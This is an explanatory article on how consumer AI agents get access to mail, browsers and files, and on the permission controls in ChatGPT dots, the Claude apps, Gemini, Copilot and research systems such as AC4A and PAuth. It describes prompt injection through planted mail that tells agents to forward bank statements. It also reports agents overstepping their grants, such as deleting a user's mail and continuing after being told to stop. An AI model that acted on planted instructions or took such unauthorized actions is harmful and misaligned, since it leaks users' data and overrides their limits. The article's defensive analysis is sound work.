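# Narrow tasks or broad access: permissions and controls for consumer AI agents

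## How an assistant gets access, and where limits can be enforced

A consumer AI agent is an assistant that takes actions in its user's accounts, browser or files, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. People use agents to sort mail, fill in web forms, tidy folders and buy things. These tasks require access, which the user gives, often by clicking through a dialog box in a few seconds. The agent's *grant* is everything it is then technically able to do, which is usually much more than the task requires. Developers, security researchers and the companies that hold the accounts disagree about how far to narrow the grant and who should keep the agent to its task.

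### From a request to an action

The language model inside an agent only produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox or press a button itself. Ordinary software around the model, called the *harness*, carries out the actions the model chooses. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model receives a list of tools, such as one for searching mail and one for sending it, and writes a structured request that names a tool and fills in the details. The harness executes the request and returns the result as text, and the model then chooses its next step.

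*Trustworthy agents in practice*, an April 2026 post from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a user who asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and vendor, categorises the expense and files it. If the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent might stop to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. The harness carries out a series of operations that the user's one-sentence request did not list, and fetching the policy would also require access to a drive the user had not mentioned.

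Software can still refuse any of these operations after the model writes the request and before the harness executes it. Surapani and colleagues argue that authorization should be checked at that point, because a model's decision to call a tool doesn't show that the user permitted the call.

### Three routes in

A *connector* links an agent to a service such as mail, a calendar or file storage. Connectors to large services commonly rely on OAuth, a standard that lets one company's program use an account at another company without the password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2024), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, explains the reasons for OAuth. Programs used to store their users' passwords, which gave them far more access than they needed, with no limit on how long it lasted or which data it covered. A user could shut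 out one program only by changing the password, which shut out all the others too.

With OAuth, the service shows the user a consent screen listing the access the program is requesting. If the user agrees, the service issues an access token, which IETF drafts define as a string representing a specific scope and lifetime, and the program includes it with its requests. A *scope* is a named category of access, and the categories for mail are coarse. In Google's published list for Gmail, one scope covers viewing all messages and settings, and another covers sending mail on the user's behalf. A third covers reading, composing and sending, and excludes only permanent deletion that bypasses the trash. A metadata scope exposes headers and labels but not the text of messages. Narrower scopes for add-ons, which are small programs inside Gmail, apply only to the current message while the add-on is running.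 No scope on the list is limited to a single sender, label or date range.

Google presses developers to request less access. In *Restricted scope verification*, it tells those whose apps only send occasional mail not to request full access to the mailbox. It also requires a security assessment of developers whose servers store or transmit data from the widest scopes. These checks vet the developer but don't change what the access token permits.

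The second way an assistant can get access is through the browser. Once a user has signed in to a website, the site treats requests from that browser as the user's. An agent that operates the browser inherits the whole session, with no consent screen and no scopes. On a shop's website, it can read past orders, place new ones and change the delivery address.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a task that needs far less access than this. An agent is told to comment on one numbered issue on GitLab, a site where programmers store and discuss code. It needs to open one page and write in one comment box, and should have no access to anything else in the session. That limit is hard to express as a rule because browser agents work through clicks and keystrokes, and a click is the same operation whether the button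 cancels an order or places one.

Agents that work on the user's own computer get their access from the operating system. A program normally runs under the account of the person who started it and can open any file that person can open. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a help page on Anthropic's programming agent, warns that the agent starts with no file restrictions configured. Once the user approves a prompt or the agent runs a shell command, the agent can reach protected university data and authentication keys on the machine.

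The remedy is a *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment that limits which files and network addresses an agent can reach. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026), the company's desktop agent for office work can access only the folder the user selects, and that access can be read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. Files are easier to divide this way than mail because people already sort them into folders, and an operating system can enforce a boundary around a folder.

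### One receipt among 40,000 messages

Suppose a user with 40,000 messages in a mailbox asks an agent to find the receipt for a €60 kettle and request a refund from the shop. The finished task involves reading one message and sending one to the shop. The user approves two scopes that are commonly combined, one for reading mail and one for sending it. The agent can now send any number of messages to anyone and read all 40,000 messages, including any that contain bank statements, medical results or password reset links.

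That percentage somewhat overstates the waste. The agent has to search for the message that holds the receipt, so it needs some kind of access to the whole mailbox, even if headers would be enough for most of the search. The user could instead open the receipt and then call on an add-on that can access only the current message, but then the user has to find the receipt. Sending requires narrower access, because the agent learns the shop's address when it finds the receipt and the task doesn't require a second recipient. Yet the mail scope can't specify a recipient. Surapani and colleagues make the general point that scopes granting permission to send mail don't specify the task, the recipient or any limit on the content.

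OWASP, a software-security project known for its lists of common risks, describes a similar mismatch in its guidance *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*. In its example, an assistant only needs to read incoming mail to summarise it, but the plugin that connects it to the mailbox can also send messages.

### Overreach and prompt injection

Broad access does no harm as long as the agent does only what the user asked. The agent can depart from the request in two ways. *Overreach* is an action beyond what the user authorised, without any attacker's influence. *Prompt injection* is the use of instructions hidden in a page, message or file, meant to redirect the agent that reads them.

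*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with a user who asks an agent to suggest which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. The agent gives her suggestions, but it also archives several threads and deletes a handful of promotional messages. She loses nothing important, but she had asked only for suggestions. The researchers' principle is that being able to delete files, for example, does not give an agent permission to delete them. In their tests of four models, agents took an action outside their authorization in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. A minority of the test situations included malicious instructions, so the figure does not measure overreach alone.

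In the refund example, overreach might mean that the agent finds three other purchases from the same shop and requests refunds for those as well. Prompt injection would need an outsider, who might send the user a message instructing any agent that reads it to forward the latest bank statement to a certain address. The agent then comes across the message while searching for the kettle. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, makes the same distinction. In that study the simulated agent starts the unwanted actions itself, whereas in the earlier benchmark from which Yan adapted the design, an attacker's text triggers them.

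The two problems call for different training. A model trained to distrust commands found in mail may still request the extra refunds, and training it to follow its user's wishes closely may not stop it from mistaking a planted command for one of them. Limiting the assistant's permissions helps with both. Anthropic notes that credentials kept out of its sandboxes cannot leak from them, whether through a careless user, the model or an attacker.

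### Four places where a limit can sit

| Where the limit sits | Who enforces it | What it could do in the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| The service holding the account | The mail provider, bank or shop, on its own servers | Refuse to send a message when the token covers only reading |
| The operating system or sandbox | The user's computer, or the closed-off environment in which the agent runs | Keep the agent's code out of the tax folder and away from unlisted network addresses |
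| The harness | The agent developer's software | Pause before sending and show the user the recipient |
| The model's instructions | Nobody outside the model | Tell the model to write only to the shop |

The service enforces the final limit, because it holds the account. If the mail provider refuses a request, no error in the model or the harness can override the refusal. OWASP therefore advises developers to put authorization in the systems that receive the requests and not to let a language model decide what to allow. But the provider's servers have very little information about the user's task. They receive a valid token and a well-formed request to send a message, and an email asking for a refund looks much like one leaking a bank statement.

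Limits in the operating system are similarly firm. According to UT Austin lecture slides on agent permissions, they hold even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, a guide for users of its programming agent, describes a setup where the operating system restricts the agent's access to files and network connections. These limits protect the user's computer much better than the user's mailbox, because the messages are on the provider's servers and reach the agent through a connector the user has allowed.

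The harness has both the user's request and the action the model proposes, so it can compare them. Checks in the harness are usually either *approval prompts*, where the user allows or refuses a single action before it happens, or *automatic review*, where a second model makes that decision. The harness can also apply fixed rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent software, not the model, enforces these rules, and written instructions affect only what the model tries to do.

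Fixed rules also have gaps. On the same page, the company explains that a rule against one command for publishing code misses the same command written slightly differently, and it refers users who need a firm boundary to the sandbox. The harness usually comes from the company that sells the agent, so users who rely on it are trusting that company's engineering.

Instructions to the model are the easiest limit to write and can express almost anything, including "only this shop" and "only this receipt", but nothing forces the model to follow them. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. Training makes such failures rarer, but Christodorescu and colleagues object that an attacker can still look for the 1% of cases that a 99% accurate gatekeeper gets wrong.

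The places that can enforce a limit most firmly have the least information about what the user wanted. The model has the most information but cannot guarantee that a limit will hold. Much of the disagreement about agents is about which of these weaknesses is more acceptable.

### Two principles from 1975

Computer security researchers faced a version of this problem long before language models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, sets out eight design principles for systems that several people share. Two of these principles recur throughout the literature on agents.

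*Least privilege* is the principle that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder recommend it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse. The refund grant falls far short of this standard, at least on the sending side.

The principle of *complete mediation* is that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." This requires a reliable way to identify where each request comes from. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed in the meantime. The "don't ask again" option in approval prompts is a remembered check of this sort.

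A mail connector can satisfy complete mediation and still protect the user poorly. The provider can check on every request that the token permits sending, without checking whether the particular message and recipient are part of the user's task. Surapani and colleagues would therefore authorize each action separately instead of relying on a broad credential issued at the start.

Least privilege is harder to apply, and Christodorescu and colleagues trace the difficulty to the word "job". A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and the user can review them at installation. An agent's job changes with each request. After the comment on the GitLab issue, the user may ask for a summary of the issue, which requires different privileges. Software then has to infer those privileges from an ordinary sentence, when the model may already have read text from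 strangers. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and people who accept both principles still draw different conclusions about agents.

### Four positions

Some people think a user should grant access for a single task, so that the agent can read the receipt and write to the shop but loses both permissions once it has sent the request. Others accept broad access to whole accounts and want a second model to check each action before it happens. People who don't trust any model with that decision want the operating system, the sandbox and the harness's fixed rules to enforce limits regardless of what the model chooses. A fourth group would let the banks, shops and mail providers that hold the accounts set their own terms for what any agent may do there.

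## What users of the main assistants can restrict

The assistants in wide use in December 2026 each combine several of these positions. ChatGPT asks its user about new websites and important actions, most Claude apps leave routine approval to a second model, and Apple's macOS keeps apps out of protected files regardless of which model they run. Someone choosing settings needs to know what the assistant can access, what it may do by default and how far the settings can restrict it. They also need to know which actions always require approval and which they must carry out themselves.

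### What a dot can reach

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched *dots*, agents inside ChatGPT that keep working between conversations. Each dot has its own computer in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps through plugins, according to *dots のご紹介* (OpenAI, 2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement. Until December, personal accounts generally needed the Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that a few Plus subscribers tried dots in November and that OpenAI opened them to everyone on the $20 plan on 2 December.

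A dot also looks for tasks that nobody has given it. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a TV the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Keverenge describes a similar service and adds that the user has to connect an inbox first. The user's approval therefore covers only the refund request, since the dot has already been reading the mail. A user who wants this kind of help has to grant access before there is a specific task to limit that access to.

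The most effective restriction is therefore the choice of which apps to connect. Users can also choose what a dot does on its own and pause it at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists two further controls: Custom Rules, where users set their preferences, and a separate check before dots act. A preference is weaker than a block because it works only when the model or the checker detects that an action would break it. For example, a rule that the dot must never write to the landlord could fail this way unless software turns it into a fixed restriction on that address.

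Dots are for adults only, and a personal account has no dot until its owner creates one. On ChatGPT's Enterprise plan, dots have been available to eligible organisations by default since 18 November, unless an administrator opts out. Personal users can stop OpenAI from training its models on what a dot does and on data from connected apps, but this setting doesn't change what the dot can access.

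### Which websites it may open

Dots and ChatGPT's other long-running tasks use a *cloud browser*, which runs on OpenAI's computers. It doesn't share open tabs, browsing history, cookies or saved passwords with the user's local browser, so it isn't signed in to any accounts at first.

OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes three settings for website access:

- *Always ask*, the default, has the user review every request to open a new website.
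- *Auto approve* has ChatGPT review the address and pause only if it seems unsafe.
- *Always allow* opens every website, and OpenAI recommends against it.

Users can also allow or block individual sites, which overrides the general setting. The security news site Xcelcor found the same three-way menu in OpenAI's help pages on 3 December, the day after dots reached Plus.

When a user allows a website, ChatGPT can visit it but still needs approval for important actions there. The website setting applies only to the browser. ChatGPT may use a connected app instead of the browser or alongside it, so if a user blocks a mail provider's website but leaves the mail connector in place, ChatGPT can still access the mailbox through the connector.

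When it launched, the cloud browser was limited to public pages, according to the July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. It couldn't accept passwords, work with password managers or complete payments, and a task that needed any of these stopped. Parents could switch the browser off on linked teenage accounts. Sign-in arrived in late August, according to Voorhees (2026) in *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, and saved logins followed on 2 December. The browser now enters accounts with the user's approval, so a cautious user can still get close to the July version by declining every sign-in.

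### Signing in with a saved login

When a dot reaches a sign-in page on a supported website, it can ask to use a login the user has already saved. The login can come from ChatGPT's own password manager, a connected 1Password vault or the password manager on the user's phone, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's release notes and help pages. With 1Password, the user picks the login, checks the website's address and approves the request. OpenAI has not published a list of the supported websites.

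Users who don't want to connect a password manager can type the password into a secure form. A second model first checks the request for signs of phishing, and the user can inspect the live page before typing. The form sends the password straight to the remote browser without showing it to the model. Xcelcor found that OpenAI gives the same assurance for logins from 1Password. This doesn't protect a password that the user pastes into the chat or leaves in a document.

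Because the model never receives the password, hidden instructions on a web page cannot trick the model into revealing it. Withholding the password does not limit what the dot can do once it is inside the account. One approval also covers later visits, since the dot stays signed in until the session expires. A user who approves a login to look up one electricity bill therefore leaves the dot with access to the account after that task is done.

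### Payments, bookings and the handover

OpenAI designed ChatGPT to ask for confirmation in the chat before it takes actions that are hard to reverse or that create a financial, legal or other real commitment, such as payments and bookings. In the United States, Plus and Pro subscribers can also let a dot check out with ChatGPT Wallet, and Keverenge reports that they still approve every purchase. However, a dot may not need Wallet if it is signed in to a shop that already has the user's card, and the user then depends on ChatGPT's general confirmation request.

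According to Xcelcor, OpenAI requires users to take over and perform the most sensitive actions themselves, including changing a password and transferring money. In the cloud browser, a user takes over through a link that opens the agent's browser on a phone or computer. A dot can therefore buy a €60 kettle once the user agrees, but the user has to make a €60 bank transfer to a friend themselves.

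Even with the handover, a dot signed in to a bank account could still read balances and past payments. That is reason enough to follow Xcelcor's advice to start with a site where mistakes would do little harm and leave the bank for later.

### ChatGPT on the user's own computer

OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes three plugins for ChatGPT's desktop app. Computer lets ChatGPT operate desktop programs such as a spreadsheet or a music player, and Browser gives it a separate browser inside the app. Chrome lets it use the user's regular Chrome browser, including sites where the user is already signed in. Browser is the safer choice for ordinary research because Chrome gives ChatGPT access to the user's existing sessions.

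All three assistants ask before accessing something new or work from a list the user controls. Users choose which desktop programs ChatGPT can use and can later remove any of them. In its built-in browser, ChatGPT asks about each new website unless the user has already allowed it or chosen a more permissive setting. According to OpenAI's instructions for its programming agent, Codex, users could respond to such a request in June 2026 by allowing the site for the current chat, allowing it permanently or declining. Allowing it for the current chat comes closest to permission limited to one task, because it ends with the conversation, but until then it covers the whole website.

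Another feature, Computer History, helps ChatGPT recall what the user did in chosen apps and websites. It is off by default, and users can exclude apps or pause it.

The narrowest option on a Mac gives ChatGPT no standing access. The user presses both Command keys to attach the front window to a chat, as a screenshot and any text the program makes available. OpenAI calls this an Appshot. It suits questions about a single message or spreadsheet, which ChatGPT can answer without operating the program.

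### Automatic review in the Claude apps

Anthropic has chosen the opposite default, *auto mode*, which replaces most approval prompts with automatic review. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company made auto mode the default in its programming agent, Claude Code, on 14 August for the Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on those plans the next week. It planned to email administrators of Enterprise accounts before changing their default.

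People who prefer to approve actions themselves can switch back. In Claude Code, they can do this from the mode menu in the desktop app or by pressing Shift+Tab in the command-line version. Anthropic did not change defaults that users had pinned, but users who had only chosen a different mode might see a one-time prompt suggesting the new mode. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to systems that others depend on.

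Auto mode has no fixed list of actions that always need the user's approval. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for a safer route or asks for permission. Manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Claude Code's reviewer should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own prohibitions, which apply even when one of their users requests the action.

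Users can also write permission rules for Claude Code, which software applies before the second model sees an action. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because these programs can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. Auto mode suspends the broadest permission rules while it is on, so the new default is stricter than the settings chosen by the users who wrote those rules.

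These users are programmers, who run far more commands than someone sorting mail, and Anthropic published the figures while arguing for auto mode. The figures are still a reason not to judge a product by its narrowest setting, because so many of these users had widened theirs.

For ordinary office work, the folder choice described earlier restricts the assistant more than the mode does, because a read-only folder stays read-only even if the reviewer would have allowed a change.

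### Gemini in Chrome and Copilot on Windows

Google separates Gemini's access to Google services from its access to the open web. In January 2026 it introduced Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets Gemini draw on services such as Gmail and Google Photos. The feature was off by default, and users could choose which services to connect. The same month, Google gave subscribers to its more expensive US plans an agent that operates the Chrome browser.

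Google's Chrome security team described the controls on that agent in December 2025. The agent needs the user's confirmation before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as banking or medical sites, and before it signs in through Google's password manager, which doesn't reveal the password to the model. Before a purchase, payment or message, the agent should either get permission or ask the user to finish the step. These controls were close to the ones OpenAI adopted for dots, though Google may have changed the details since then.

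Microsoft built its controls into the operating system. In the test version of Windows that it described in late 2025, Copilot's agent worked in a separate workspace under its own account, and the feature stayed off until an administrator of the computer enabled it. An agent could then request access to the user's standard folders, such as Documents, Downloads and Pictures. The separate account is important because it lets Windows block the agent from files that the user can open. Microsoft may have changed these preview settings before offering the feature more widely.

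### Macs, OpenClaw and Muse

Apple's controls apply to every program on a Mac, including agents. ChatGPT's Computer plugin, for example, needs the macOS Screen Recording permission to see the screen and the Accessibility permission to operate other programs. These broad permissions determine only whether ChatGPT can control the computer at all, so the user relies on OpenAI's software to limit it to the chosen programs.

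Full Disk Access is the broadest file permission on a Mac. It is off by default, and a single switch gives a program access to backups and to data from Mail, Messages and Safari. This was tolerable when the programs requesting it were mostly backup and antivirus tools. Pandey (2026) reported in *Apple wants to stop you from blindly trusting AI agents* on 3 October that Apple plans stricter controls on this permission because agents are gaining access to files, messages and browsing history. Mac users can already leave Full Disk Access off and allow access to folders such as Documents separately.

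The person who installs OpenClaw, a free open-source agent, makes nearly all of these decisions. According to its documentation in early 2026, the agent's tools ran directly on the owner's computer by default, with the same access as the owner's account. The owner could block particular tools, require approval for shell commands and turn on a sandbox that had no network connection by default. OpenClaw can therefore be among the most tightly confined of these agents or among the least, depending on its owner's skill. In the incident Yan recounts, OpenClaw deleted a safety researcher's mail.

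Meta's Muse competes with dots and is free wherever Meta offers it. Keverenge writes that Muse can watch eBay listings and flag emails the user might have missed. Flagging emails requires continuing access to the user's mailbox, even if the user never asks Muse to send anything. Keverenge's article doesn't cover Muse's permission settings.

### The assistants compared

| Assistant and date of the settings | What it can reach | Default | Narrowest setting | Needs the user's approval | The user must do it |
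|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT dots and cloud browser, December 2026 | Connected apps, allowed websites, accounts the user signs in to | Ask before each new website | No connected apps, *Always ask*, no sign-ins | Use of a saved login, payments, bookings | Password changes, money transfers |
| ChatGPT desktop app, 2026 | Allowed programs and websites, including signed-in Chrome sessions | Ask before each new website | Share one window as an Appshot | New websites | Enter passwords in the browser, never in the chat |
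| Claude apps, October 2026 | Connected services and chosen folders | Automatic review on Pro, Max and Team | Manual approval, one read-only folder | No fixed list in auto mode | In Claude Code's auto mode, sending code or secrets outside |
| Gemini in Chrome, December 2025 to January 2026 | Websites in Chrome, connected Google services | Personal Intelligence off | No connected services | Sensitive sites, saved logins, purchases, messages | Sometimes the final step |
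| Copilot's agent on Windows, late 2025 preview | Its own workspace, standard folders on request | Off | Leave off, or refuse the folders | Access to folders | Enable the feature as administrator |
| Programs on a Mac, 2026 | Data the user has opened to each program | Full Disk Access off | Separate folders only | Protected data, screen recording, control of other programs | Enable Full Disk Access in the system settings |
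| OpenClaw, early 2026 | Whatever the owner's account can open | Tools run directly on the computer | Sandbox with no network | Whatever the owner configures | Whatever the owner configures |
| Meta's Muse, December 2026 | Mail and online listings, among other things | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

### Which limits software enforces

Two entries in the same column of this table can differ greatly in strength. Some restrictions hold whatever the model decides. For example, macOS won't let a program access a protected file without permission. An agent in a cloud browser can't use the cookies in the user's own browser because its computer doesn't have them. The secure sign-in form sends the password by a route that bypasses the model.

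Lists of allowed and blocked websites can be nearly as firm, because ordinary software can compare an address with a stored list and get the same answer every time. The comparison doesn't require a model, although OpenAI's help page for the cloud browser doesn't specify which component makes it. Under *Auto approve*, however, ChatGPT itself judges whether an address seems safe.

Confirmations before important actions are different because they depend on a model detecting, for example, that the next click will submit a payment. Whether that is the agent's own model or a second one, it can be wrong. OpenAI writes that ChatGPT "is designed to request confirmation", which describes intended behaviour but doesn't guarantee that the action will be blocked without it. The handover for money transfers has the same weakness, since a transfer form is also a web page with fields and a button. The handover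 is best treated as a strong convention unless the bank enforces it too.

In its account of Chrome, Google explicitly distinguished between confirmations triggered by ordinary software and those that depend on the agent. The software checks sites against a fixed list of sensitive ones and triggers a confirmation for any match. For purchases and messages, Google said only that the agent would try to get permission.

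Anthropic's term *hard deny* can be misleading. The reviewing model never approves an action it has classified as forbidden, but it could misclassify a leak as a routine upload. Claude Code's permission rules don't depend on this kind of judgement, though they have the gaps in wording described earlier.

The safest way to use ChatGPT for the kettle refund is without connecting the mailbox. The user opens the receipt on a Mac, attaches that window to a chat, asks for a draft and sends it from an ordinary mail program. ChatGPT can read only that one message and cannot send email.

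If the shop accepts refund requests only through its website, the user can keep the setting at *Always ask*, approve the shop's address, sign in there and confirm the request when the dot is ready to submit it. The dot then has no access to the bank statements in the mailbox. It can still see every past order in the shop account, and only its training, the check before it acts and the confirmation prompt prevent it from requesting refunds for the other three purchases.

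## The case for granting access one task at a time

If a dot's access to the shop covered only the kettle order, any request to refund the three other purchases would fail, regardless of the model's output. This is a *task-scoped grant*, which covers only what one task needs and ends when the task ends.

### The same limit for mistakes and attacks

An agent may go wrong because it misread the request, its model is unreliable, or a stranger planted instructions in a message. In each case it can do only what its permissions allow, so the person setting them doesn't have to predict the cause.

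*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) presents a permission system for agents and gives two examples that involve no attacker. An agent asked to find a good flight might buy one, and an agent asked to find room in a calendar might delete events to make room. The system handles both as it would handle a hijacked agent, by checking only whether the user has allowed a purchase or a deletion.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines *T*<sub>q</sub> as the smallest set of actions that fulfils a request *q*. Actions are distinguished by their details, so writing to the shop and writing to a stranger are different actions. Any action outside *T*<sub>q</sub> is a *privilege escalation*. If *G* is the set of actions a grant allows, everything in *G* but not in *T*<sub>q</sub> is available for misuse, and a perfect task-scoped grant would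 allow no such actions. Ji and colleagues concede that *T*<sub>q</sub> may be unknown in advance, and much of the research on narrow grants consists of ways to estimate it.

An agent with perfectly chosen permissions can still do its task badly. For example, an agent allowed to edit only one document can still ruin that document. Sharma and Grossman therefore call access control necessary but insufficient.

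### Powers that should not be combined

Two widely used rules apply only to combinations of powers, which avoids having to list every action. In June 2025 the programmer Simon Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read a planted instruction, fetch private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack. Besides sending email, external communication includes opening web addresses, since an agent can leak data by putting it in the address.

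Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, allows an agent at most two of three properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three properties should not work unsupervised, and Meta suggests human approval as one form of supervision. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes deletions and purchases as well as leaks.

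A mail connector that can read and send has all three properties by itself. The messages are private, strangers wrote many of them, and the agent can send their contents to other people. The simplest remedy is to let the agent write drafts and leave the sending to the user.

Both rules mainly guard against attackers and do much less to prevent overreach, which can happen even when an agent reads nothing written by a stranger. The agent that deleted a safety researcher's mail needed only access to the mailbox and the power to delete. Because a session that satisfies the Rule of Two can still cause harm, the rule works better as a minimum requirement than as a substitute for narrow access.

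### Advice from Spain's data protection authority

On 27 October 2026 Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published ten recommendations for people who use assistants and agents. The AEPD's *Asistentes y agentes de IA* advises users not to grant unlimited access. Where a service offers the choice, users should let the agent read data but require approval before it changes or deletes anything, and should give it access to one folder or calendar instead of the whole account or device. If the service offers no such limits, users should consider whether the task justifies connecting it at all.

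The guide also includes a version of the rule about combinations, advising against giving one task content from strangers, access to private information and the ability to act in the user's name all at once. It gives "summarise my new emails and reply to everyone" as an example of a request to avoid. Users who need all three should require confirmation before anything leaves the account, whether a message, a payment or a shared file.

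The AEPD argues that because no measure completely removes the risk of hidden instructions, the best protection is to limit what a deceived agent can do. It also tells users to state what the agent must not do, whom it may write to and how much it may spend, but warns that these written limits don't replace permissions and confirmations. Users should avoid "always allow" unless they really need it and understand what it covers.

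Much of this depends on settings that the user's assistant may lack, so the guide also has recommendations for providers. According to *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* (Hennis, 2026), these include permissions that users can understand, configurable confirmation for high-impact actions and a way to stop the agent immediately.

### Five ways to narrow a grant

The coarsest way to limit an agent's access is by tool. An agent without a tool for sending mail cannot send any. AgenTRIM, a research framework from 2026, offers the agent only the tools that each step of a task requires and checks each call before it runs. In its developers' tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks, the framework substantially reduced successful attacks while the agent still completed most of its work.

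A grant can also cover a single call, so an agent allowed to send one message needs the user's approval again to send a second. Without such a limit, many small actions can add up to a large one, as when an agent makes twenty payments that are each below the cap. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources on agent authorization, name limits on such totals and enforcement at the moment of each call as the two main unresolved gaps.

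Limits on arguments, the details filled in for each call, are more precise. They can fix the recipient of a message, the amount of a payment or the folder that holds a file. Sharma and Grossman describe Progent, an earlier system in which developers write these rules, such as a list of people an email tool may write to. Ordinary software then checks each call against the rules.

The fourth way is to restrict the data the agent receives. A search for a receipt could return only the order number, the price and the shop's address. The agent could not leak the rest of the message, or the other 39,999 messages, because it would never receive them.

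Finally, a grant can expire. Sharma and Grossman explain why this matters even when a grant is narrow in every other respect. Suppose a user lets an agent change events on one date so it can move a meeting. If the permission remains in place, the agent can later use it to delete a different event on the same day.

### How AC4A divides up a calendar

An agent that only has to add one event usually gets access to the whole calendar. AC4A replaces this with permissions that each pair a resource with an action. The resources form a tree, as folders do on a computer, and in the calendar example each year contains months and each month contains days. The actions are *read*, *write* (which includes deleting) and *create*. A user who wants help finding a free afternoon in June might grant this:

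`Year(2026)::Month(June), read`

AC4A intercepts the agent's call before it reaches the calendar and works out which permissions the call requires. It then subtracts the permissions the user has granted and blocks the call if any remain. For example, a request for events from 1 January to 15 February requires permission for 46 days, so if the user has granted only January, 15 days are missing. The software can show the user the missing days, which makes it clear what to add.

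Sharma and Grossman tried this on a trip using Outlook's calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. With no permissions, the agent couldn't read the calendar for June. Once it had the June permission, it could read that month but not July, and couldn't add an event on 29 June. On Expedia, it could look at every flight but could book flight DL 1847 only after the user allowed that booking. AC4A then blocked it from reading the credit card.

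The same permissions worked in a browser, where AC4A covered forbidden parts of the page with dark boxes before the agent saw it. The agent could view flights, for example, but not a pop-up for car rental. This partly solves the problem that a click is the same operation whatever the button does, because the agent sees only the buttons it may press.

Someone has to write a file that tells AC4A what each part of a web page is. The researchers wrote one for Outlook without Microsoft's help, but a redesign of the page could break it. They consider keeping such files up to date their system's biggest practical weakness. The agent can still see any part of a page that the file doesn't mention. Spending limits are also awkward, because "checkout under $200" has to be a separate resource from "checkout".

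These case studies show that the mechanism works in the situations the researchers chose. The researchers triggered the forbidden requests by hand and reported no success rates, so the case studies don't show how often an agent with these permissions would finish ordinary tasks.

### Permissions that include the amount and the payee

AC4A runs alongside the agent. The service holding the account could instead accept narrower permissions itself, and a standard for this already exists. *Rich Authorization Requests*, which the IETF published in 2023 as RFC 9396, extends OAuth so that a program can send a structured description of what it wants to do, rather than just a named scope. For a payment, this can include the amount, the currency and the payee's account. The bank can show these details on its consent screen and issue a token that is valid only for that payment.

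The standard supplies the format, but each service has to define and enforce the types of request it accepts. For example, a mail provider could define a request type for sending one message to one address.

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, doubt that this is enough for agents. They argue that a task with many steps would need a separate approval for each, and that some values don't exist when the user gives permission. For example, a user can't specify "a quarter of my balance" as a fixed amount before the bank reports the balance. This objection is strong for long tasks but weak for a single purchase at a known price, where the user would want to see the amount and the payee anyway.

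### Permissions derived from the request

*Beyond OAuth* proposes PAuth, a system in which the user's request itself serves as the permission. Each service receives the request and uses a language model once to translate it into the exact call the service should expect. This expected call is an *NL slice* (NL stands for natural language). Ordinary software then compares the agent's calls with the slice.

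Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance to Citi from an account at Chase. Chase works out that it should expect one transfer to Citi for a quarter of the balance. Citi reports a balance of $400 in a signed record that also states where the figure came from. The researchers call this record an *envelope*. The agent passes the envelope on but cannot alter it. Chase then accepts a payment of $100 to Citi and refuses $101, or $100 to anyone else, unless the user explicitly approves.

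A general spending cap could not do this. Sharma and colleagues point out that a limit of $500 per transaction doesn't entitle an agent to pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100.

In tests, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks in banking, workplace chat, travel, office work and shopping. It also blocked all 634 improper calls, which changed details, substituted tools or skipped conditions such as a budget check. Forty-four of the tasks needed at least three tool calls and 26 needed at least five, so approving each call by hand would have been tedious.

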